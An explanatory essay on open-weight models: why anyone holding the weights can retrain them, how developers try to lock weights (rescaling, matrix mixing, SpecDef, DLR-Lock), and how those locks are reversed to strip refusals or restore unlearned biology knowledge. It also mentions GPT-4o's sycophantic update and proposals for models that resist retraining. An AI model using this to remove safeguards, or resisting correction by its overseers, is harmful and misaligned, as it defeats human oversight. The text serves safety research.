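# Why anyone holding open model weights can in principle do whatever the original developer can

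## What a developer releases and what it keeps

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Meta's Llama, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude instead keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send in their questions over the internet. A developer that publishes weights gives up much of its control over the model. According to the equal-powers claim, an outsider (anyone else who holds a copy) can technically do to the model whatever the developer can, and any advantage the developer still has comes from a secret, computing power or data.

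The best open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open model's score on a common index of ability and measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the real gap may be longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026. Someone who misuses a downloaded model can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight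 models* page lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, another Chinese open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

### Weights, gradients and training steps

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training means adjusting the weights until those probabilities are good. To do that, a developer needs a measure of error, called the loss, and a way to calculate how each weight affects the loss, called the gradient.

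The smallest possible model has one weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times the input. If *w* starts at 1 and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6, the model outputs 2. Using squared error, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as *w* changes, here 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because it is negative, raising *w* slightly would lower the loss. A training step subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from the weight. With a fraction of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, the output rises to 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. One more step takes *w* to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03.

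Now a second person copies the finished weight, 2.92, and wants the model to output 2 when the input is 2. On this example the output is 5.84, the loss is about 14.7 and the gradient is 15.36. One step lowers *w* to about 1.38, the output to 2.77 and the loss to 0.59. To do this, the second person needed the weight, the formula and one example of the behaviour they wanted, but not the original example or any knowledge of how the first person arrived at 2.92.

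That second stage is fine-tuning. In a real language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed correct answer with a score. The model produces attempts, a program or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, still using a gradient to adjust the weights.

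Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe full fine-tuning as starting from the existing weights, Φ₀, and ending at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, that meant 175 billion numbers for every new version. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is a cheaper way to make such a change. A model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W*₀ and trains a correction to it, so that the model computes with

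*W*₀ + *BA*

where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries. If *B* has four columns and *A* four rows, the two together have about 98,000. *B* starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before, and training then moves only the small matrices.

Training GPT-3 with LoRA took 350 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.2 terabytes, and the file that recorded the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Across the four model families that Hu and colleagues tried, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. After training, the user can add *BA* to *W*₀ to get an ordinary set of weights that runs at the ordinary speed. So a person can change a released model without retraining all of it, though they still need machines large enough to hold it.

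### What goes into a finished model

The weights are one product of a long process, and calling a model "open" obscures how much of that process the developer keeps private. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that "open" versus "closed" is a false choice. They divide an AI system into computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question), operational control and records, and people. Each can be open to a different degree. A slightly different division is more useful for determining who can retrain a model.

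| Input | What it is | In a typical open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The form of the calculation: how many layers, of what kind, in what order | Yes; nobody could run the weights without it |
| Final weights | The numbers at the end of training | Yes |
| Training code | The programs that ran training across thousands of chips | Seldom in full, though general fine-tuning software is public |
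| Pretraining data | The huge body of text on which the model first learned to predict tokens | Seldom; at most a description |
| Post-training data and reward environments | The examples, tasks and graders that turned a text predictor into an assistant | Seldom |
| Earlier checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved along the way | Sometimes the model as it stood before post-training |
| Compute | The chips, and the time on them | No; outsiders must buy or rent their own |
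| Staff knowledge | What the engineers learned, failed runs included | In part, through technical reports |

Some developers, such as Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, publish their post-training materials as well as their weights. Ai2 (2026) describes how the company Goodfire used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour in a model back to its training.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to the usual pattern. Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task at once, and reworked its training software so that extra computing power kept improving the model (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of this training, but not the tasks, the graders or the software. They can also get something like an earlier checkpoint, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's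 Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and Moonshot had already released K3's weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. That is far more than the memory of any single chip, so compute limits what outsiders can do with a model this size.

Building a rival to Kimi from scratch would take nearly everything in the table, but changing how Kimi behaves takes only the architecture, the weights, enough compute and some examples or graders. An outsider can supply their own examples.

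### Open release and hosted access

K3.1 Pro was a closed model for its first twelve days. Moonshot launched it as a paid online service on 23 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, every question went through Moonshot or a service it supplied, and only Moonshot could alter the weights. Anyone with a copy can now alter them.

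Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. The host of a closed model can use filters to block dangerous questions or answers, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. A developer can ship the same filters with an open model, but these are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies.

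The sharpest difference is that a developer can recall a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could have stopped distributing that model or published a better version and hoped that people switched, but the existing copies would have gone on working.

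A developer therefore has to finish its safety work on a model before releasing the weights. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working software attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. A company that only hosts its model can make such a change at any time, or rely on a filter instead.

Some hosts of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, and the host runs the training and keeps the weights. Researchers have used such services to undo safety training, as Casper and colleagues point out, but a host can inspect the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the result. Open weights also have benefits that no hosted service quite matches. The release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let independent researchers study the internals of a near-frontier system without asking its developer.

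A licence does not restore the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, which carry a recognised open-source licence such as Apache or MIT. Those licences permit modification, so an outsider who retrains a model under one of them does not break its terms. Other developers write their own licences and forbid certain uses. They can sue violators they can identify and reach, which may deter a company with offices and assets but will do little against an anonymous user. Neither kind of licence can technically prevent someone from retraining the model. Casper and colleagues accordingly class acceptable-use policies as non-technical measures.

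*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes a protocol meant to make such agreements easier to enforce. Users of a shared model put down a deposit, which they lose if they break the agreement, and tens of thousands of hidden "fingerprints" in the model help prove where a copy came from. The penalty comes only after a violation, so a user who accepts the loss or isn't caught can still break the agreement.

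### The proposal for a character that only its developer can change

Because filters, recall and licences have limits, a developer may want to build protection into the weights themselves by giving the model a character. Forethought, a research organisation, uses "character" to mean the stable dispositions that shape how an AI system acts when a situation is ethically significant and the right course is unclear. It argues that AI character will affect the concentration of power, the risk of global catastrophe and the chance that AI systems take over. If so, a developer that releases a well-behaved model has good reason to want the good behaviour to last once other people hold the weights.

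Character training is the part of post-training that shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values. The developer writes down the traits it wants and fine-tunes the model on responses that display them. Anthropic first made this a stage of its training with Claude 3 in 2024. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Anthropic's description of it, which gives curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness as examples of the traits.

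The leading laboratories do not publish their full training recipes, but outsiders have built their own. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to take on each of eleven characters, including a loving one and a saboteur that hid malice in helpful-sounding advice. They described each character in about ten first-person statements, had a larger model respond in line with those statements, and trained the small model to prefer those responses to its own. They then trained the small model on long texts it had written about itself and on conversations it had held with itself. All the training used LoRA. The trained characters withstood hostile prompts better than a character set by instructions alone. But prompts do not change the weights, and the experiment also shows how readily someone other than the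 developer can overwrite a character by training, which does.

OpenAI has also tested whether a good character can withstand harmful fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data to conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction by people). They then fine-tuned this model and a comparison model to give bad medical advice. On three broad tests of good behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, the comparison model's scores fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27, while those of the model with trained traits fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. The two models differed much less in the medical behaviour that the fine-tuning targeted, with one health score falling by 0.35 in the comparison model and by 0.31 in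 the other.

The trait training mostly stopped the damage from spreading, but it did much less to prevent the damage that the fine-tuning was meant to do. It is also unclear what caused the first effect, because the comparison model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar result.

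They want models that stay steerable in helpful directions but become harder to steer towards harm, which they say is especially important for open-weight models. They also warn against "lock-in" of an undesirable character. A developer can be wrong about what it has trained, as OpenAI was with GPT-4o, and it could not fix the mistake in a model that resisted all retraining. The stronger proposal is therefore a character that outsiders cannot train away but that the developer can still correct.

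Jagadeesh and colleagues distinguished between helpful and harmful changes. The stronger proposal, which they did not test, distinguishes between the people making the change, even when they start from the same weights and want the same alteration. A developer might manage this by withholding something, such as a checkpoint saved before it made the character durable. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the second person in the one-weight example, where the step depended on the weight, the formula and the new example, not on who did the calculation.

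## The argument that weight access gives equal powers

The one-weight example carries over to models of any size. The argument for the equal-powers claim runs as follows:

1. Training is a calculation. Its result depends on the starting weights, the data, the procedure, the compute that carries it out and any private information that goes into it.
2. Nothing else about the person who runs the calculation, such as their name, employer or part in making the model, affects the result.
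3. Two people with the same inputs can therefore reach the same model.
4. A developer that publishes a model's full weights gives every outsider the same starting weights.
5. If the developer can then make a change that an outsider cannot, the developer must have some other input that the outsider lacks: a secret, compute or data.

Anyone who proposes a model that only its developer can retrain should therefore be able to name something the developer has that outsiders lack. An unpublished training method would qualify, but only until someone published it or worked it out.

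### Whether it matters who runs the training

Some of the best evidence on this comes from research on how to check a developer's account of its own training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, treat the final weights as the output of a process with three inputs: the data in order, the settings needed to repeat the run (including the seeds that fix its random choices) and noise from the hardware. The trainer's identity is not an input. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) similarly describes the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings and the sequence of data.

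The result is only nearly deterministic because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies build up over many training steps, so two runs of the same recipe diverge. A developer repeating its own run on different chips would see the same effect.

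Engineers can remove this noise. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled the rounding and got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the noise for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum, made each random number depend only on the seed and its position, and fed in the data in an order that did not depend on the number of machines. Anyone can replay a step of the run on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and check that every digit matches. The check is meant to catch developers who misreport their training, and it works only because a training step gives the same result whoever runs it.

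Most outsiders don't need to match an exact set of weights. Many different sets will make a model stop refusing certain requests, for example. Outsiders also don't need the developer's data to move the weights in a particular direction. Choi and colleagues describe how a dishonest trainer could invent examples whose gradient pushes the weights wherever the trainer chooses.

### What a lock has to achieve

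*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) gives precise definitions for the value of a withheld input. Its own method, DLR-Lock, replaces parts of a model with parts that do nearly the same job but take more resources to train. The definitions apply to any lock of this kind.

Call the original model *f* and its weights θ₀. A locking mechanism *M* takes the model and some private information *s* and produces a locked model *g* with new weights θ′:

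*g*(·; θ′) = *M*(*f*, θ₀, *s*)

The developer publishes θ′. The attacker has θ′ and knows how *M* works, but does not have *s*.

The assumption that an attacker knows the method follows a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should be able to lose its cipher system to the enemy without coming to harm. In the modern version, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Any secret may leak, so a designer should have few of them and be able to replace them easily. That is harder with open weights than with ciphers, because an army can issue new keys but a developer can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded.

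Sakamoto and colleagues next define the adaptation cost. Let *T* be a task that the attacker wants the model to do and *p* the level of performance they want. The adaptation cost is the cost of the cheapest strategy, *A*, that gets there:

*C_T*(*g* → *p*) = min *C*(*A*), over all strategies *A* that bring *g* to performance *p* on *T*

The strategy has to be one the attacker can carry out in practice. If they must try twenty settings before one works, all twenty attempts count towards the total effort.

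A successful lock has to meet two conditions. The locked model must be almost as good as the original on every task, with a loss no more than a small amount ε higher. It must also cost at least κ times as much to adapt, for every task and every level of performance:

*C_T*(*g* → *p*) ≥ κ × *C_T*(*f* → *p*)

The locking factor, κ, is greater than 1, and compute is measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour). If a change takes 100 GPU-hours on the original model and κ is 5, the same change takes at least 500 GPU-hours on the locked one.

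The left side of this inequality can also represent the resources an outsider needs to make a change with only *g*, and the right side what a developer that has kept *f* needs to make the same change to the original. So κ measures the advantage the developer gets from keeping the original weights to itself. The definition puts no limit on the resources used for locking, on the grounds that the developer locks the model only once. But a developer that corrects its model every few months and releases each new version locked would need those resources every time.

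The locking factor compares one adaptation with another, but Sakamoto and colleagues note that one attacker could recover an unlocked model and pass it on. If recovery took 10,000 GPU-hours and a hundred people used the result, that would be 100 GPU-hours per person, and each later change would take only the usual amount of compute. A lock therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share, even if it would stop most people working alone.

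### Outsiders who can rebuild the model

No lock can stop someone who can afford to build an equivalent model. One way is to pretrain a new model from scratch. The other is distillation, in which a new "student" model with no lock learns to reproduce the probabilities that an existing "teacher" gives to each possible next token. Distillation needs only the locked model's outputs, and those outputs have to be good for anyone to want to use the model.

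Sakamoto and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can afford neither route. Their definitions also imply a ceiling on κ. An outsider can always rebuild the model and then fine-tune the replacement, so, provided that the replacement is as good as the original,

*C_T*(*g* → *p*) ≤ min(*C*_pretrain, *C*_distil) + *C_T*(*f* → *p*)

Dividing by the compute the change normally takes shows that κ can be at most 1 plus the compute for rebuilding divided by the compute for the change. Suppose rebuilding takes a million GPU-hours. A lock could in principle multiply the compute needed by up to 10,001 for a change that normally takes 100 GPU-hours, but by at most 11 for one that normally takes 100,000. A lock could therefore help most against small changes, such as removing refusals.

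Sakamoto and colleagues say that pretraining and distillation cost about the same, to within an order of magnitude. They cite *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. When a teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient than ordinary pretraining, up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. Given enough compute or data, pretraining did at least as well. An outsider with an open-weight model already has a teacher, so distillation may be the cheaper way to rebuild it. This is not guaranteed, because past a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. The experiments also measured how well models predicted text, not the skills that reinforcement learning adds later, so the cost of distilling a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is much less certain.

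In their work on defences, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also leave out attackers who can train a model from scratch or distil one. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) notes that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, which would make protecting the released one less relevant.

*Gradient Immunity* concerns a partly open release in which the provider protects a small set of weights that matter for safety, for example by encryption, and outsiders can train only the rest. The equal-powers claim does not cover this case, because outsiders don't have the full weights. This exception holds only if the protection prevents outsiders from getting a readable copy of those weights. "Freezing" a weight normally just means configuring the training software not to update it, and an outsider with a readable copy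 can configure their own software to update it.

### What is possible and what people can afford

The equal-powers claim is about what an outsider can technically do, which may be far more than they can afford. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. A safeguard that added a million dollars to the cost of every change would stop most people, though a government or a large company could still get past it.

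To assess the risks of gpt-oss before its release, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an outsider would have technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on chips. They also assumed that this person could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Safeguards against retraining matter most for outsiders like this, because they need an existing model to start from.

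Wallace and colleagues then took the role of attacker, using the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. In effect, they assumed as a precaution that outsiders could do whatever the developer could, and used the developer's results to estimate the worst that outsiders could do. Outsiders may be able to do less, because OpenAI's team also had unreleased internal datasets.

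### Skill, earlier checkpoints and time

Skill may be a fourth advantage, alongside secrets, compute and data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Anyone can learn much of this skill from published research, or hire someone who has. A person without it will waste more training runs, but the adaptation cost already includes those. One expert can also retrain a model and post the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

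A developer can rely more on outsiders' lack of skill to prevent accidental misuse than to prevent deliberate attacks. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards sturdier, from a "security regime", which involves motivated attackers of varying skill and means. An obstacle that takes expertise to remove may be adequate against accidents, but it holds off determined attackers only until someone with that expertise takes an interest.

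A checkpoint saved earlier in training could give the developer a more substantial advantage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights, and therefore harder to adapt. If so, the developer could retrain from an earlier, more adaptable checkpoint, while outsiders would have to start from the finished model.

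Better technique can make up for some of this. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from the broad mix of text used in pretraining to a narrow set of new examples. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes tests of a more gradual switch on checkpoints from different stages of a one-billion-weight model's pretraining. With the gradual method, longer pretraining did little or no harm, and the last checkpoint gave the best score on one of the two datasets. The tests covered only a small model and a harmless kind of fine-tuning, so they do not show that technique could replace a checkpoint saved before a developer deliberately locked its model.

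A withheld checkpoint fits the list as a secret, since it is a set of numbers that only the developer has. Some developers give up this advantage by publishing their checkpoints. Open-1B's developers released one for every hundred steps of training, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release of the major intermediate checkpoints from the latest version of Apertus, a Swiss open model.

Time is the developer's only advantage that doesn't come from withholding an input. A developer has its model before anyone else does and can experiment with it for months. Money can't entirely make up for that, because each training step starts from the result of the one before. But the head start shrinks once the weights are public. Any lock built into them also becomes easier to break, because the released weights stay the same while chips get cheaper and researchers publish new attacks. A lock that costs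 ten million dollars to break on the day of release may cost far less to break five years later.

### Why the model would need a secret to recognise its developer

One proposal is to give a model a character that the developer can correct and outsiders cannot. Suppose the developer trains the released weights for a thousand steps on some correcting examples. An outsider who runs the same number of steps with the same weights, examples and settings will get the same model, apart from rounding differences. If the training changes the character for the developer, it therefore changes it for the outsider too. The outcomes can differ only if the developer's run includes something that the outsider's does not.

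A line in the training text saying it comes from the developer would not be enough, because anyone can type it. The developer needs something that outsiders can't copy, guess or work out from the weights, such as a cryptographic key or a set of unpublished examples. A model with its own disposition to resist retraining would likewise need a way to distinguish the developer's training from anyone else's.

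Even if the developer keeps a secret well, an outsider may be able to get around it. The part of the model that recognises the developer is itself made of weights, which the outsider can train, so they may be able to remove that part without knowing the secret. For the secret to be useful, the developer also has to make that part hard to remove without it.

A simpler arrangement does not require the model to recognise anyone. The developer keeps the unlocked original weights secret, corrects them, locks the result and publishes it as a new version. It never has to unlock the copy it released. The only difficulty is making the lock strong enough that outsiders cannot break it.

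### Which copy the developer can correct

Publishing a corrected version of an open-weight model would still leave the old copies in use. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that it cannot add protections to released copies or revoke access to them.

To keep some contact with its users, the Apertus team requires people to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models, and can then send updates to those who deploy them. This should help a hospital or company that wants the corrected version, but it does nothing about someone who prefers the old version and ignores the message.

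An outsider who downloads a copy of the weights has more practical control over that copy than the developer does. The outsider can run, retrain, duplicate or delete it, and the developer can do none of these things to it without the outsider's cooperation. A secret key for correcting the model would not change this, because the developer would still need access to the machine where the copy is stored. The equal-powers claim compares what two people could do if each had a copy, so it overstates the developer's control over a copy that someone else holds.

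This makes a strong lock risky as well as useful. If the developer discovers a flaw in a locked model, well-meaning users who would have fixed their own copies must wait for the developer to do it. Sakamoto and colleagues accept a milder form of this problem with DLR-Lock, which makes all fine-tuning take more resources, even for harmless purposes.

### What would count as evidence

The strength of a lock on model weights is the least compute that any attack needs to adapt the model. An attack that works in 200 GPU-hours shows that this amount is at most 200, but even after ten attacks fail, an eleventh might succeed with little compute. Experiments can therefore show that a lock is weaker than its designers hoped, but only a proof can guarantee that attacks need at least a certain amount of compute, and only for the attacks it covers. For example, the minimum that Sakamoto and colleagues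 prove for DLR-Lock covers only the simplest form of fine-tuning.

Breaking one defence doesn't show that every defence will fail. The case is stronger if people with modest budgets break many defences that work in different ways. A defence that survives deserves more confidence if its testers studied how it worked, chose their attacks accordingly and used a lot of compute. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses several case studies to caution against relying too heavily on current defences.

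Surviving an attack also does not show that a lock favors its developer, because it may hinder the developer just as much. A direct test of the proposal would ask two teams to make the same change to the same locked weights, but give only one team the developer's secret. If that team succeeded easily and the other failed after determined attempts, the secret would have given the developer a real advantage. That result would be important, but it would not contradict the equal-powers claim, which makes an exception for secrets.

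The claim would be false only if the second team failed despite having every input the first team had. If training is a calculation, that can happen only through rounding noise or chance. The strict form of the claim is therefore close to a truism, and experiments are unlikely to overturn it. They can, however, measure how much harder a change is for an outsider when the developer withholds a key, some data or computing power.

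## Mathematical results on locks built into the weights

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. A developer could therefore try to lock its model by releasing a set that is very hard to train.

A network with two weights shows how this might work. It multiplies the input by *W*₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by *W*₂. With *W*₁ = 2, *W*₂ = 3 and an input of 1, the output is 6. Before release, the developer divides the first weight by 1,000 and multiplies the second by 1,000, giving 0.002 and 3,000. The output is still 6, and it is unchanged for every other input too, because ReLU either leaves a number as it is or sets it to zero.

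Suppose an outsider wants the output to be 9. The loss is (6 − 9)² = 9 in both versions, but the gradient on the first weight is −18 in the original and −18,000 in the rescaled one. A training step that subtracts 0.01 times the gradient raises the original network's output from 6 to 6.8. The same step raises the rescaled network's first weight from 0.002 to about 180 and its output from 6 to about 540,000.

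A far smaller step of one eighteen-millionth of the gradient would work here. It moves the first weight to 0.003 and the output to 9, but it moves the second weight by less than a billionth. In a real model, many weights have to change together, and a step small enough for the most sensitive ones hardly changes the rest.

Anyone who looks at the weights can see this lock, because one weight is tiny and the other is huge. An outsider can remove it by multiplying the first by 1,000 and dividing the second by 1,000. They don't even need to know the developer's number, because any two positive weights whose product is 6 give the same network, so they could set both to about 2.45. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that in a larger network, an attacker can compare the sizes of the weights in each layer and rebalance them.

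Rescaling may not achieve much even if nobody reverses it. Sakamoto and colleagues tested rescaling by a factor of 100 on a small problem, finding two matrices whose product equals a given matrix. Plain gradient descent diverged or stalled. Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, still converged at every learning rate they tried, though more slowly than without the rescaling.

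### Mixing weights together

A developer can make the change less obvious by mixing weights instead of rescaling them. In some parts of a language model, one matrix multiplies the result of another with no ReLU or similar operation in between. The developer can pick any invertible matrix *A*, replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

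A badly chosen *A* can make both matrices awkward to train. An outsider can remove it with singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. The sizes of the stretches are the matrix's singular values. The outsider multiplies the two released matrices, which cancels *A*, then decomposes the product and divides each stretch evenly between two new matrices, which are the same whatever *A* was.

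Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. The known ways to change weights without changing outputs follow a few simple patterns, such as rescaling, reordering and inserting invertible matrices, and an informed attacker can recognise and reverse them with almost no effort.

### Why curvature affects the number of training steps

Rosati and colleagues studied how well a developer could lock a model by making it slower to train. They focused on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. In the two-weight example, rescaling raised the curvature along the first weight from 18 to 18 million. Where curvature is high, the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance, so large steps overshoot.

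Let *L* be the most that the gradient can change per unit of movement in the weights, and *D* the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the best possible method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the lowest loss after *t* steps, where

*t* ≥ √(2*LD*² / ε) − 1

If *L* grows a millionfold, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grows about a thousandfold. For plain gradient descent on losses that are not bowl-shaped, that number grows with the square of *L*. Both are worst-case figures, so an actual training run may need far fewer steps.

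According to the formula, a developer could slow training by increasing either *D* or *L*. Rosati and colleagues see little hope in increasing the distance *D*, because a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks and earlier attempts to increase the distance did not work. They also considered trapping the training run in a region where the loss is high but every small step raises it further. Such regions are rare in large networks and hard to find, and training methods that add randomness can escape them, so the remaining option is to increase *L*.

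### Slowing training with SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues built on this analysis to develop SpecDef, a method that increases curvature by inflating singular values. They prove that a network's greatest curvature is at least the top singular value of one of its inner weight matrices, multiplied by factors that depend on the data and the surrounding layers. Inflating that matrix's top singular value can therefore make the whole network harder to train.

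Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 5 and another by 2. SpecDef might multiply the larger stretch by 10,000, making it 50,000, and add a layer right after it that shrinks the same direction by a factor of 10,000. Together, the two layers do what the original did. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family as gpt-oss-120b, took less than 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, standard benchmark scores changed by no more than about one percentage point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

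If an outsider trains the modified model with steps of ordinary size, the model diverges. Steps small enough to be stable may be so small that the computer rounds them away.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised its score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, above 60 per cent within about 120 steps. They then multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by 10,000. Every fine-tuning run diverged within about 20 steps, with final scores near or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They counted a run as diverged once the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, reasoning that a broken model is no use to an attacker.

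The multiplier has to be large to stop training. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 10,000 stopped every LoRA run, but 1,000 stopped only some. Small multipliers sometimes made training faster, because they enlarged the gradients without making the steps unstable. Three training methods designed to allow for curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

These tests show that SpecDef can stop someone who fine-tunes the model in the usual way, but not that it can stop someone who knows it is there. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could restore each original matrix simply by multiplying the inflated version by the layer that compensates for it. They didn't try to hide the change, because they had a more general result that also applies to hidden versions.

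### The limit on slowing training

That result has two parts. Theorem 7 concerns which changes to a network can raise its curvature without limit. Curvature comes from products of the data, the slopes of operations such as ReLU, and the weight matrices. If the data are bounded and those operations don't amplify their inputs, only the weight matrices can grow without limit, so a developer who wants unlimited curvature has to inflate those matrices' singular values.

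Theorem 8 gives an upper bound on the number of layers an attacker needs to add to reverse this. Let *M* be the largest singular value in any of a network's *n* weight matrices. An attacker can reduce the largest singular value to the *k*-th root of *M*, without changing the outputs, by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers.

If *M* = 1,000,000 and *k* = 3, the attacker can replace a matrix that stretches some direction by a million with three matrices that each stretch it by 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. A network with 30 such matrices would gain 60 layers. At least one of the three replacements must stretch some direction by 100 or more, because if each stretched by less than 100, together they would stretch by less than a million.

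The attacker needs only the released weights to do this. If the developer squares *M*, raising it from a million to a trillion, the attacker needs six matrices instead of three to get back to 100. To double the attacker's work again, the developer must square the singular value again, and the numbers soon become too large for a computer to handle accurately.

Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem by inflating one layer of the unlearned Llama model. With a multiplier of one million, fine-tuning still diverged after they added one layer. After they added two, as in the worked example, the model passed 60 per cent on the biology test in 100 steps, compared with 80 steps for a model that was never inflated. They needed three added layers to overcome a multiplier of one billion.

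Undoing SpecDef was harder when it covered a whole model. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million weights, whose refusals ordinary fine-tuning could remove within ten steps. When every layer was inflated by a factor of 100,000, they had to make the model about four times larger before they could train it. A factor of one million required a model about six times larger. More layers were necessary because even moderate stretches compound when every layer has them.

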